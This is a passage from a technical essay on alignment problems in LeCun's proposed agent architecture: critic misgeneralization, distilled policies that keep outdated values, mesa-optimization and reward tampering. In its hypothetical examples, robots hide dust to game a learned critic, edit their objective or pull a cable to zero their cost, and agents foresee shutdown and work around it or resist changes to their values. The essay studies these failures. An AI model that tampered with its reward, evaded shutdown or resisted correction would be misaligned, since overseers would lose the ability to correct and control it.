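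In a footnote to his critique of LeCun, Byrnes calls penalizing the unfamiliar the kernel of a promising research direction, but says that the obvious versions would cripple an AI's ability to learn new things, make new connections and do research. A new solar cell design, for example, is valuable partly because nothing in the training data resembles it. A penalty strong enough to block every strange plan will also block such inventions, and if builders weaken it until the AI is useful, it may no longer block the strange plans that exploit a detector.

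The penalty could apply only to situations that are unfamiliar to the detectors. A new arrangement of atoms in a solar cell wouldn't necessarily make a human face harder to classify, so a laboratory AI could explore chemistry freely while staying cautious about people. This separation would be much harder for an AI that designs medicines, schools or ways of caring for children, because its best ideas would put people in situations that no one had labelled, where the detectors would be least reliable.

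## How the trainable critic departs from the fixed objective

Even with perfect detectors, the fixed objective could score only the states that the planner has simulated, and planners can't simulate very far ahead because each extra step takes computing time and adds prediction error. The critic estimates the objective's score for everything after the last simulated step.

The critic usually estimates most of the total cost, because it covers every step beyond the end of the plan. If the objective assigns every step the same cost and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the share of the total beyond the first *H* steps is γ^*H*. With γ at 0.99, the critic estimates 97 per cent of the total for a three-step plan and 61 per cent for a fifty-step plan. The planner would have to imagine about 230 steps to reduce the critic's share to 10 per cent.

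### How a critic learns

LeCun's simplest scheme trains the critic to predict the intrinsic cost at a single moment, a fixed time δ later. If δ is one minute and a pan catches fire ten minutes after the robot walks away from a lit hob, the fire doesn't raise the cost that the critic learns to predict from the state in which the robot walked away. LeCun also mentions more complex schemes that predict the discounted sum of future costs.

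The usual way to learn such a sum is temporal-difference (TD) learning. When the agent moves from one state to the next and the objective returns a cost *c*, the estimate *V* changes by a fraction α of its error:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,c_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

Suppose the robot leaves the hob on, the pan starts to smoke, and a fire then costs 10. Both estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. After the first fire, the estimate for a smoking pan is 5, but the estimate for leaving the hob on is still 0. After the second fire, the estimates are 7.5 and 2.5.

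Only *c* in this formula comes from the fixed objective. The rest of the target is the critic's own estimate for the next state, so an error there spreads to the states that lead to it. In the plain form of the method, the agent also receives *c* only after it has acted, so the planner has to use the critic's current estimate when it considers something new.

### Dust under the rug

Suppose a cleaning robot's objective charges 10 for each unit of dust left in the room at the end of the day, whether or not anyone can see it. The planner looks only a few minutes ahead, so the critic has to estimate the charge from the state in which a plan ends. It uses two features, the amount of dust *d* and the amount of visible dust *v*:

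$$V = w_d\,d + w_v\,v$$

In training, all the dust is visible, so *d* and *v* are always equal, and any two weights that add up to 10 predict the charge perfectly. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent raises them equally until they stop at 5 and 5. Then the robot considers sweeping a unit of dust under the rug.

| Plan | Effort | Critic's estimate | Planner's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
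| Leave the dust | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Vacuum it up | 7 | 0 | 7 | **7** |
| Sweep it under the rug | 1 | 5 | **6** | 11 |

The robot hides the dust. That evening the objective gives a penalty of 10, which is 5 more than the critic predicted, and an update with a step size of 0.5 raises *w_d* to 7.5. The total penalty for hiding dust is now 8.5, so the robot vacuums the next day. The new weights overestimate the penalty for visible dust at 12.5, and correcting this lowers them to 6.25 and 3.75. The total for hiding dust is then 7.25, which is still slightly worse than vacuuming.

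This is a small case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched its reward only in training. The objective was right, and the world model correctly predicted that the dust would end up under the rug. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 10. The technical alignment problem*, which Byrnes revised in January 2026, notes more generally that many different critics fit any given history of rewards. One of these critics values the reward signal itself, and no history of rewards can rule it out.

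Byrnes describes a related error, in which the critic learns from the right event but attributes it to the wrong cause. If Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her twin Jessa, the victim becomes wary of Jessa. The critic also can't attach a value to something the world model has no concept of.

The robot would have avoided its mistake if its training had included a single day with hidden dust, or if its planner had simulated the rest of the day. In either case, LeCun's intrinsic cost would have scored the hidden dust directly. Neither remedy is reliable for an agent designed to devise untried plans whose effects take years to appear.

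### When the correction comes too late

Reinforcement learning can correct such errors after the agent has tried the new action, because the critic then has a real score to learn from. This works well for dust, but badly for a box of old letters that the robot has thrown away. The robot will learn not to do it again, but the owner won't get the letters back.

In his 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes applies the same point to an agent that has copied itself out of the laboratory or edited its own reward function.

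Developers currently manage bad behaviour with what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it does something unwanted, change the reward or the training, and try again. He expects this to keep working for a while. It would fail with an agent that plans well enough to foresee being switched off and work around it, much as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.

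A commenter under *Reward Function Design* suggests that an agent might treat reward as evidence about what is valuable, instead of as the thing to maximise. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid irreversible acts, since later evidence might show that its estimates were wrong. Byrnes replies that how a trained agent relates to its reward depends on the algorithm. He says most algorithms would produce a reward maximiser after unlimited time in a finite, fully explored environment, but he sees no general rule for other conditions. Designers would therefore have to build the caution in. The dust critic lacks this caution, because it returns 5 for hidden dust even though its training data would fit any value from 0 to 10.

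### Critic errors in working planners

How much harm a critic's error can do depends on the planning horizon. If the world model is exact, the search is perfect and the critic is never wrong by more than ε, the chosen plan is worse than the best one by at most

$$2\,\gamma^{H}\varepsilon$$

With an error of 5, γ = 0.99 and a three-step plan, this allows a loss of up to 9.7. Planning further ahead lowers that limit slowly, and a trained world model adds its own errors.

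*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) found that the critic in TD-MPC2, the planning agent for simulated robots, persistently overestimated future reward, particularly on bodies with many joints. It also proved that critic and world model errors affect planning separately, so improving the world model doesn't correct the critic's errors.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the overestimates to a mismatch in the training data. The recorded actions are chosen by the planner, but the TD target uses the value of the action that the policy would choose next. The data may not include that action, so the critic has to estimate its value without having trained on it, and an estimate that is too high raises the targets for earlier states. When the researchers added a planner to another agent, MR.Q, it overestimated much more than TD-MPC2 did. But TD-MPC2's overestimates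 remained high in the environments where its policy did better alone than with planning. The planners' performance did not track the accuracy of the world models.

A critic that is accurate on familiar states doesn't guarantee good performance. In the *Dream-MPC* experiments, lower returns went with larger critic errors for every method of choosing actions. Yet when TD-MPC2 trained without its planner, the agent performed worse even though its critic was fairly accurate. *Dream-MPC* suggests that this critic's training data may not have included the actions that lead to high reward.

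One remedy is to train several critics and penalise a plan when their estimates for its final state differ. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes a planner that does this as part of a larger change to TD-MPC. For the cleaning robot, suppose five critics with different starting weights estimate the cost of hidden dust at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. Adding the deviation as a penalty, plus 1 for effort, gives hiding dust a total cost of 8, so the robot vacuums without having to make the mistake first. If all five critics had started from zero, they would all have returned 5, and the penalty would have been zero.

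These experiments mostly use simulated bodies that have to walk, run or balance. They measure whether a critic overestimates reward, which is easier to detect than whether it has learned to value the wrong thing. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes expects the problem of learning the wrong values to get worse as agents become more inventive. The planner's search will find strange plans that the critic rates too favorably, just as it finds a detector's mistakes. People would call this exploiting an error, but the agent could not distinguish it from a clever solution.

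### The addictive drug

Byrnes's clearest example of goal misgeneralization is the many people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's innate reward function would favour the drug, but the learned value function counts against it and determines their choice. Some people go further and take medicine that changes a drug's effect on them. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids. Byrnes describes this as in effect editing their reward function to agree with their learned values.

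LeCun's cost module would allow the same outcome. Suppose the imagined pleasure gives an intrinsic cost of −8 and the critic adds 20 for being addicted. The total cost is 12, compared with 0 for abstaining, so the agent abstains.

The drug example does not clearly show a departure from the fixed objective. Withdrawal, illness and lost friends are unpleasant too, so a critic that predicted lifetime reward perfectly might also assign the drug a low value. The learned values depart from the fixed ones only if taking the drug would bring more reward overall. A person who never takes it can't find out, because TD learning corrects an estimate only when the agent reaches the state in question. Their estimate of the drug stays the same, whether or not it is right.

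Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), and says he avoids cigarettes for the same reason. Programmers would want this behavior if the agent is protecting values they like, but not if it is protecting a mistake. For example, a far-sighted cleaning robot whose critic valued rooms that merely look tidy might avoid the situations that would teach it about hidden dust.

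Byrnes expects agents with goals for the distant future to resist changes to their values by default. A man campaigning for nuclear disarmament, for example, would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. Byrnes doesn't think this resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome the way their values change with age. But when an agent does resist, an engineer can't predict what it will do by reading the fixed objective, even though being able to read that objective was one of the main reasons for keeping it separate.

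### Fitting the critic too closely or too loosely

Training the critic to match the objective exactly is the right solution only if the objective itself is right. Suppose the cleaning robot's objective gets its dust reading from a camera that can't see under the rug. The owner would still put the cost of dust hidden there at 10.

| Critic's estimate for hidden dust | Objective counts hidden dust | Objective misses hidden dust |
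|---|---|---|
| Before the robot has hidden any | 5 | 5 |
| After it has hidden dust many times | 10 | 0 |

More training brings the critic closer to the owner's wishes in one column and further from them in the other. Byrnes calls the failure in the second column *over-sculpting*, because the agent's learned desires fit a faulty reward too well. *Under-sculpting* is the opposite failure, in which training stops while the desires still depend on accidents of generalisation, as with the 5 in the first row.

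The dilemma is sharpest when the agent can tamper with its own reward. A perfectly accurate critic would give the highest value to hacking the reward function to set the reward to its maximum. A critic that gave this plan a low value would be wrong about the reward, and Byrnes defines such an error as misgeneralization. He concludes that an update is good only if it brings the critic closer to what the designer intended, whether or not it makes the critic more accurate. The learning rule has no access to the designer's intentions, so somebody would have to decide which updates to block.

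Engineers could stop training the critic at some point and let the world model keep learning. The agent could still learn that Kampala is the capital of Uganda without changing what it values. Machine learning engineers often do something similar, stopping training early because a network tends to learn the broad pattern in its data before it learns the noise. Byrnes doubts that this would work for values. A rule against misleading people isn't obviously simpler than a rule against getting caught. He thinks the agent would learn the second rule first, since people's annoyance follows directly from catching it, and stopping early would then preserve the wrong rule.

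He is more hopeful about stopping particular updates in particular situations, as he thinks the brain does when it leaves its model of other people unchanged while they are absent. But values that stop updating cause other problems. The agent's final values may depend on the order of its experiences or even on the random numbers at the start of training. The associations of concepts such as helpfulness also change as the agent learns, so a value attached to one of these concepts may come to favour something else.

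Byrnes warns that people underestimate this last problem. When asked whether a strange future would count as "human flourishing", they consult their own feelings about it, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. A machine without human social instincts could rely only on its learned associations. A commenter on the post disagrees, saying that language models already reason in some detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. The commenter also argues that people learn much of their morality from culture and deliberate reasoning, and that some people came to care about distant strangers this way. If that is right, a critic's departure from its innate objective can be an improvement, though a designer could hardly rely on this.

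### Reading and editing a critic

Supporters of separated designs can reply that the critic is at least a component with a known location and function, whereas a language model has no single output for how good a situation is. An engineer can give the critic an imagined state and check its estimate before the robot acts. This test would immediately reveal the 5 for hidden dust, and a day of training on hidden dust would fix it.

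This is an advantage, but the engineer has to think of hidden dust first. A single number also doesn't show what the score is based on. A critic could return 10 for visible dust because it scores all dust as bad or only visible dust as bad, and the engineer could tell which only by testing a case that separates the two. The engineer would learn more from Byrnes's thought assessors, which produce hundreds of separate predictions.

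In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues traced which objects on the screen raised or lowered the critic's value estimate in an agent that played the video game CoinRun. They then edited the network to make the agent blind to particular hazards, and it failed more often because of those hazards. The network's features were much easier to interpret when the agent had trained on many different levels. CoinRun has only a few kinds of object, whereas a household critic would have to cover thousands, including people.

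A more ambitious plan is to write the values in directly. In 2023 Byrnes proposed finding a concept such as human flourishing inside a trained agent, editing the critic to give that concept a very high value, and changing the learning rule so that this value could never fade and no other could rival it. John Wentworth had suggested something similar in 2022, though he expects beliefs and desires to be mixed in one learned structure, which would leave no separate critic to edit. Byrnes expects them to be in two separate structures, both hard to read. He has become more pessimistic about his plan because the concept would keep changing after the edit.

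An engineer could repair the dust critic by hand, setting *w_d* to 10 and *w_v* to 0, because the example names both features. In a real critic, the engineer would first have to find which entries of the latent state represent dust. The edited weights would then be as vulnerable to encoder drift as a fixed objective is.

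## How policies distilled from planning carry values into network weights

A household robot would act from its policy most of the time, but a policy outputs only an action. An engineer can't tell from that output why the action seemed good, whereas a critic at least provides a score.

### From a plan to a reflex

A planner that compares 100 sequences of ten actions runs the world model 1,000 times before the robot moves, while a policy needs one pass through one network. Several policies, each specialised for certain tasks, can also run at the same time. LeCun therefore has the agent plan a task for a while and then distil the results into a policy. If *ǎ*[t] is the action that the planner chose in state *s*[t], training adjusts the policy *A* to lower

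$$\sum_t D\big(\check a[t],\, A(s[t])\big)$$

Here the divergence *D* measures how far the policy's action is from the planned one. In slides for a physics colloquium, LeCun (2022) calls this step "Compiling Mode-2 into Mode-1". Afterwards the policy can act alone or supply a first draft that the planner improves.

Game-playing programs repeat this step in a loop called *expert iteration*. The planner finds better moves than the policy would, the policy learns to copy them, and the improved policy guides the next round of planning. MuZero's policy learns from visit counts, which are higher for moves that look good during search. If 40 of 50 simulations begin with one move and 10 with another, the policy's training targets are 0.8 and 0.2.

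A network can learn much of a planner's skill by copying it. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to predict how Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, would rate each move. Without searching, the network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025), a policy for simulated robots imitates a planner and then guides it. The method learned difficult forms of locomotion from less data than earlier planning agents needed.

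### What the policy keeps

Suppose a robot carries trays from a kitchen to a dining room. Route X takes 3 minutes and 2 units of energy, and route Y takes 6 minutes and 0.5 units. Its planner minimises travel time in minutes plus *w* times the energy used.

| | Route X | Route Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with *w* = 1 | 3 + 2 = **5** | 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 |
| Cost with *w* = 5 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 6 + 2.5 = **8.5** |

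The robot plans the trip 500 times with *w* at 1, and its engineers distil the results into a policy. All 500 examples show route X. Then electricity becomes expensive, and the owner raises *w* to 5. The planner would switch to Y immediately, but the policy keeps choosing X, at a cost of 13 per trip instead of 8.5, until somebody retrains it.

The planner prefers X whenever *w* is below 2, so any weight from 0 to 1.9 would have produced the same 500 examples. Because the policy reproduces the planner's choices but not the trade-off behind them, an engineer who has only the policy can't tell whether the planner gave energy any weight.

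A policy can also preserve a mistake after engineers have corrected it. In the earlier soup example, the concept detector mistook a toddler under a blanket for laundry. If the planner has routed the robot straight past many such heaps, the policy has learned to do the same. Repairing the detector would change the planner's route, but a robot following the old policy would still carry the soup over the child.

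LeCun's configurator adjusts the policy for the task at hand, which suggests a partial solution. Engineers could give the policy the cost weights as an extra input and train it on plans made under many different weights, so that it switched to Y when *w* passed 2. This would work for trade-offs covered by the training plans, but not for a new cost term, since the policy would have no input for it.

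### How old choices steer new searches

Turning the planner back on doesn't fully remove the old values, because many planners use the policy to decide what to consider. In MuZero, each simulation picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

*Q* is the average value the search has found for the action so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *N* counts visits. *P* is the *policy prior*, the probability the policy gives the action. Schrittwieser and colleagues set *c*₁ to 1.25 and *c*₂ to 19,652, so the last bracket stays close to 1.25 throughout a search of 50 simulations. The middle term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, but a low prior makes that bonus small.

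Suppose the reward predictions already reflect the new energy weight, but the policy still favours X. The search tries X first and estimates its value at 0.5. The table shows when the search would first try Y. MuZero gives untried actions an initial value of 0. The middle column shows a case more favourable to Y, in which Y starts with the same value as X.

| Policy's probability for Y | First try if Y starts at 0.5 | First try if Y starts at 0 |
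|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10th simulation | 32nd |
| 5% | 20th | 99th |
| 1% | 100th | about the 1,600th |

MuZero uses 50 simulations per decision in Atari games, so with a prior of 1 per cent it would never try Y. With a prior of 10 per cent, it would try Y on the 32nd simulation. If Y then turned out to be worth 0.8, the remaining 18 simulations would also go to Y. But X would still have 31 visits to Y's 19, and MuZero chooses actions by their visit counts, so it would favour X, the worse route, by 62 per cent to 38.

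Those percentages are also the policy's next training target. Training would raise its probability for Y from 10 towards 38 per cent, and later searches would try Y sooner. If the policy had started at 1 per cent for Y, the search would never have tried Y and the target would have been 100 per cent for X, so training would not have corrected the policy.

During training, MuZero mixes random noise into the prior for the first move, which helps the search explore moves that the prior rates as unlikely. If the noise makes up a fifth of the mixture and favours the two routes equally on average, a route's probability rises from 1 per cent to an average of about 11 per cent. The noise does not change the prior deeper in the search tree.

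LeCun's planner can also inherit old choices if it starts from the policy's draft and improves it by following gradients. Suppose the draft takes route X, to the left of a counter, but route Y, to the right, scores much better on the objective. Every path in between runs through the counter, so small improvements to X never lead to Y, and the planner returns the best version of X it can find. TD-MPC2 is less exposed to this problem because only 24 of the 512 action sequences it samples in each round come from its policy.

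### How much of the planner ends up in the policy

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measures what planning contributes at each stage of MuZero's training and use. The eight tasks include Atari games, control of simulated bodies, Go on a small board and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On the paper's scale, an untrained policy scores 0 and the full agent scores 100.

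| How the agent uses search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Looks only one step ahead to train the policy | 46.7 |
| Searches to produce the policy's training targets | 68.5 |
| Searches to choose actions while collecting training data | 66.7 |
| Does both during training, then acts from the policy alone | 90.3 |
| Does both and keeps searching after training | 100 |

An agent that stops planning after training keeps about nine-tenths of its score. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that leaving search out of the finished agent may be a sensible way to save computation. This would appeal to the maker of a battery-powered robot, but the robot would no longer respond to a change in its objective.

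The median hides large differences between tasks, and a distilled policy adequately replaces some planners but not others. Search after training made a big difference in Go and in the pendulum task Acrobot. Throughout training, MuZero also played substantially better with planning than with its policy alone in the three environments that He and colleagues studied.

An engineer who wants to remove the old values could give every action the same prior, but the search would then try more actions that MuZero's model predicts badly, as He and colleagues found. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first one, which ignores the prior and tries every action. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations tried each action once, and the agent did much worse than with its policy alone, even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model. The critic had learned little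 about actions that the policy rarely chose, and it rated some bad moves too highly. After a change of objective, the prior biases the search towards outdated choices, but it also keeps the search where the model and critic are most reliable.

### Running past the coin

A policy can also learn the wrong goal even when the objective stays the same, as the dust critic did. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. A second agent, a mouse in a maze, was trained with cheese always in the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Both agents still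 avoided obstacles well.

Many of these agents reach the coin anyway, because it can lie in their path. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and got the moved coin in 59 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, and the first agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An engineer who looked only at how often the agent got the coin might think it had half learned the right goal.

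Langosco's agents learned directly from rewards, not from a planner, but distillation would leave the same ambiguity. A perfect planner with the objective of reaching the coin would also run right in every training level, so a policy trained on its recorded actions couldn't learn from them whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level. The planner itself would turn back for a moved coin if its objective and world model represented the coin correctly.

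Langosco and colleagues found that the error became rarer as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues report that an agent could find coins anywhere after training with coins in only the rightmost fifth of each level. *CoinRun* describes another agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward information, and turned back for a coin where the standard agent got stuck. All of these remedies are easier to apply when the designer already knows that the coin's position is the problem.

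### Planning inside the policy

A policy may learn to plan inside its own network instead of only learning habits. It could then pursue its copied goal in situations that the original planner never encountered.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which can process its input repeatedly, to play Sokoban by trial and error. They gave it no world model or search procedure, yet it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues found that a network of this type represented the directions in which it would later push boxes, and that editing these representations changed what it did.

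In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs of lookahead in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which trains on the results of tree search. In positions with one clearly best line, a simple probe of the network predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Chess has fixed rules, so the results don't show that a household robot's policy would plan in this way.

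Such a network needs some internal standard for choosing one future over another. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the name *mesa-optimizer* for a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and warned that its objective might differ from the one used in training. In the tray example, if route X were blocked, such a policy might find another fast route that uses a lot of energy. It would be more capable than a policy that had only memorised X, and people would find it harder to notice that its values were out of date.

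Engineers may be able to change such a goal directly. Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied one of the maze-solving networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) and found eleven channels that tracked the position of the cheese. They could partly control where the mouse went by altering these channels. They also found that the network pursued different goals in different contexts, so editing one goal might leave others in place.

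### Changing the reward after training

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test of how fast an agent adapts to a new reward. A simulated car can reach either of two goals. One pays 4 and the other pays 2, so the agent learns to head for the 4. The researchers then cut that reward to 1, and at first let the agent practise only close to the goal that had changed. An ideal planner would immediately head for the other goal from everywhere else.

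The researchers count how much further training an agent needs before it does so, giving less weight to periods when it already succeeds part of the time. An ideal planner scores 0. MuZero's best version scored about 2,240 steps, and Sarsa(λ), a method without a world model, scored about 7,300. Doubling MuZero's simulations from 50 to 100 made no substantial difference, and the amount of noise in the policy prior mattered more. MuZero adapted best when noise replaced a fifth of the prior, and it no longer learned the right behaviour when noise replaced three-fifths or more.

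van Seijen and colleagues suspect that MuZero adapts slowly because parts of it assume that the agent will go on behaving as before. They show the effect with simple agents in a grid world. An agent whose model predicted one step ahead scored 1,680, while one whose model jumped five steps ahead scored 34,770. Where the agent will be in five steps depends on what it usually does, so the five-step model had absorbed the old goal along with the layout of the grid.

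In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) ran an improved version of the test on a simulated arm with two targets. DreamerV2, which acts from a policy, and PlaNet, which plans at every step, both failed to adapt because of their learned reward predictions. When the researchers kept the old training data, the agents continued to overestimate the reward at the changed target. When the researchers cleared that data, the agents learned the new reward there but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

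An advantage of a hand-written objective that runs inside the planner is that if engineers change a formula, the new version applies to every state at once, with nothing to unlearn or forget. The critic and the policy would still need retraining, though.

Neither study tests the policy separately. A direct test would distil a policy from a planner, change the reward, and compare the two before any retraining. In a similar experiment in 1982, the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unpleasant by pairing them with illness. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The effect may not apply as clearly to people, since Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to produce it in humans had failed.

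### Keeping the policy up to date

The most thorough remedy is to retrain the policy after every change of objective. With a hand-written objective, engineers can score stored situations under the new formula, plan again from each one, and train the policy on the new plans. Suppose the robot has stored a million situations, each new plan takes 50 runs of the world model, and each run takes a millisecond. That adds up to 50 million runs, or about 14 hours on one processor. This is acceptable if the objective changes once a year, but not if a configurator adjusts the objective's weights every few minutes.

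MuZero Reanalyze, Schrittwieser and colleagues' variant for learning from less data, shows that replanning old experience is practical. It searches again from past positions with the latest network and uses the fresh results for 80 per cent of its policy updates. It learned from 200 million Atari frames, compared with the standard agent's 20 billion, and reached a median score of 731 per cent on a scale where a human tester scores 100. The reward in each game stayed the same, so these results don't show whether replanning would work after a change of objective. After such a change, the new searches would start from the old policy prior, and engineers might have to add noise to it before replanning.

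The choice of which situations to update also matters. Wan and colleagues compared two simple agents with the same kind of model. One updated its value estimate only for its current state, and the other updated states picked at random. Only the second adapted to the new reward. A robot that replans only the trips it makes today will therefore keep its old policy for the rest of the building.

A remedy that takes less computation is to check the policy's proposal against the current objective before acting. To score a ten-step proposal, the robot runs its world model ten times, compared with 1,000 times for the planner described earlier. LeCun's Mode-1 already lets the agent predict one step ahead, though only to improve the world model. The latent safety filters that cut the number of spilled sweets work on a similar principle, which is some evidence that such checks help.

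This kind of check works well for guardrails, because a proposal either respects a guardrail's limit or breaks it. It is much less useful for trade-offs. Route X scores 13 under the new energy weight, but that score alone doesn't show that a better route exists. To find out that Y has a better score, 8.5, the robot has to evaluate Y, which is planning. The check also relies on the same detectors and world model as the planner, so it would approve a route over the toddler if they still classified her as laundry.

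Engineers could also let the policy handle familiar situations and have the robot plan whenever a state looks new. Hamrick and colleagues tested how much planning helps in unfamiliar places by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and then moving them to mazes of a different kind. With the learned model, performance improved very slightly as search increased to 125 simulations, then fell sharply with more. A perfect simulator gave better results, but agents trained directly on the new mazes did much better than that. This remedy relies on planning in unfamiliar states, but planning was weakest there because the policy and critic guiding the search had not been trained on those mazes either.

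The remedy also fails in the tray example. Both corridors are familiar to the robot and only the price of energy has changed, so a detector for new situations would not trigger. Engineers could instead label each policy with the version of the objective and the weights it learned under, and make the robot plan whenever the label is out of date. This would be very easy to build, but each time the owner changed a weight, the robot would be slow at even its most familiar jobs until retraining finished.

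## Who or what may change an immutable module

An owner who adds a penalty for hidden dust changes the part of the robot that LeCun calls immutable. LeCun writes that this part, the intrinsic cost, must be "not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)". Taken literally, the words in brackets rule out changes by the owner too. "Immutable" can mean three different guarantees, which take very different amounts of work to provide.

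| Guarantee | In software | In hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Training never updates the module | leave its parameters off the list that training adjusts | nothing |
| The agent cannot rewrite it | run it as a separate program that the agent has no permission to edit, and check a cryptographic signature at every start | a separate chip that takes in states and returns scores, with no line for new code |
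| People cannot rewrite it | destroy the signing key, so that nobody can authorise a new version | read-only memory in a sealed case, with no update port |

LeCun clearly states that training cannot change the module. His phrase "external modifications" could mean tampering by the agent, an attack by a hacker or an update from the manufacturer. He doesn't say which, and he describes no mechanism to prevent any of them. Locking out the manufacturer would remove one of the main advantages of a separate objective, which is that people can replace it. The sensible reading is that neither training nor the agent is allowed to change the module but authorised people are, although the configurator can still change the module's weights.

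It is hard to let people change the module without letting the agent change it too, because both can use the same update port. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one. Requiring signed updates would stop this until the agent obtained the key or persuaded an engineer to sign. An agent can also reach the scoring program through ordinary actions. In some versions of Super Mario, for example, a particular sequence of moves runs arbitrary code. Locking the module doesn't protect the connection from the module to the planner, or prevent the agent from building a second robot without the module.

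Everitt and colleagues mention isolating or encrypting the reward process, but they don't expect these defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. They would rather build agents that have no reason to tamper.

### When an agent gains by editing its objective

Suppose the kitchen robot earns 5 points a day for delivering meals. It finds a way to rewrite its objective so that it earns 10 points a day whatever happens. The edit takes effect on the second day, and from then on the robot has no reason to deliver meals, so it stays on its charger.

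| How the robot scores the next three days | Leave the objective alone | Edit it |
|---|---|---|
| By the score it will receive each day | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 5 + 10 + 10 = **25** |
| By its present objective, assuming it will go on delivering | 15 | 15 |
| By its present objective, predicting that it will stop | **15** | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 |

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) calls these three agents hedonistic, ignorant and realistic, and proves a theorem about each. A hedonistic agent does best by giving itself an objective that always returns the maximum. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may ruin itself by accident. A realistic agent makes only changes that leave its behaviour equally good by its original objective. Hibbard had already shown that an agent will leave its objective alone if it edits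 itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem on realistic agents removes that condition and covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

The later paper explains the difference with causal influence diagrams, which draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a score that the agent is maximising. For an ordinary reinforcement learner, one path runs from today's action to the state of the kitchen and on to the score. Another runs from today's action to tomorrow's reward function and on to tomorrow's score, and that path makes tampering attractive. Write *S*ₜ for the state at time *t*, Θₜ for the reward function in force at that time, and *k* for the present. The remedy is to replace the sum on the left with the one on the right:

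$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent's present reward function scores every future state, and the agent can't influence that function because it was in place before the agent acted. Today's action may still affect the score indirectly, by changing tomorrow's reward function, which changes tomorrow's action and the state that results. An agent that accounts for this effect has a reason to preserve its reward function, while an agent that plans as if its present reward function determined all its later actions has no reason to change or protect it.

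These results assume that the objective is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might otherwise change its objective to convince others that it will cooperate. Privacy conflicts with inspection, which advocates claim as a benefit of a separate objective. If owners read the code and switch off robots whose objectives worry them, the code affects the world directly, and a far-sighted robot could gain by showing them a more reassuring objective.

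### LeCun's planner and its critic

LeCun's planner evaluates imagined states with its present intrinsic cost, so it has no direct reason to edit that cost. It also chooses a whole sequence of actions as if it would carry them all out, which makes it more like the ignorant robot in the table than the realistic one. It would neither rewrite the module to get a better score nor protect it.

The critic can bring the motive back, because it learns from the costs in memory, including any that a faulty module put there. Suppose a cable works loose one evening and the module reports a cost of 0 until morning. The critic learns that low costs follow a loose cable. It might then predict a cost of 6 for an ordinary evening and 0 for one with the cable out. If pulling the cable takes an effort of 2, the planner compares 6 with 2, and the agent pulls the cable. A critic-driven agent therefore pursues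 the score it will later receive, at least where its experience includes such accidents. The same is true of agents that plan with a reward head, such as MuZero.

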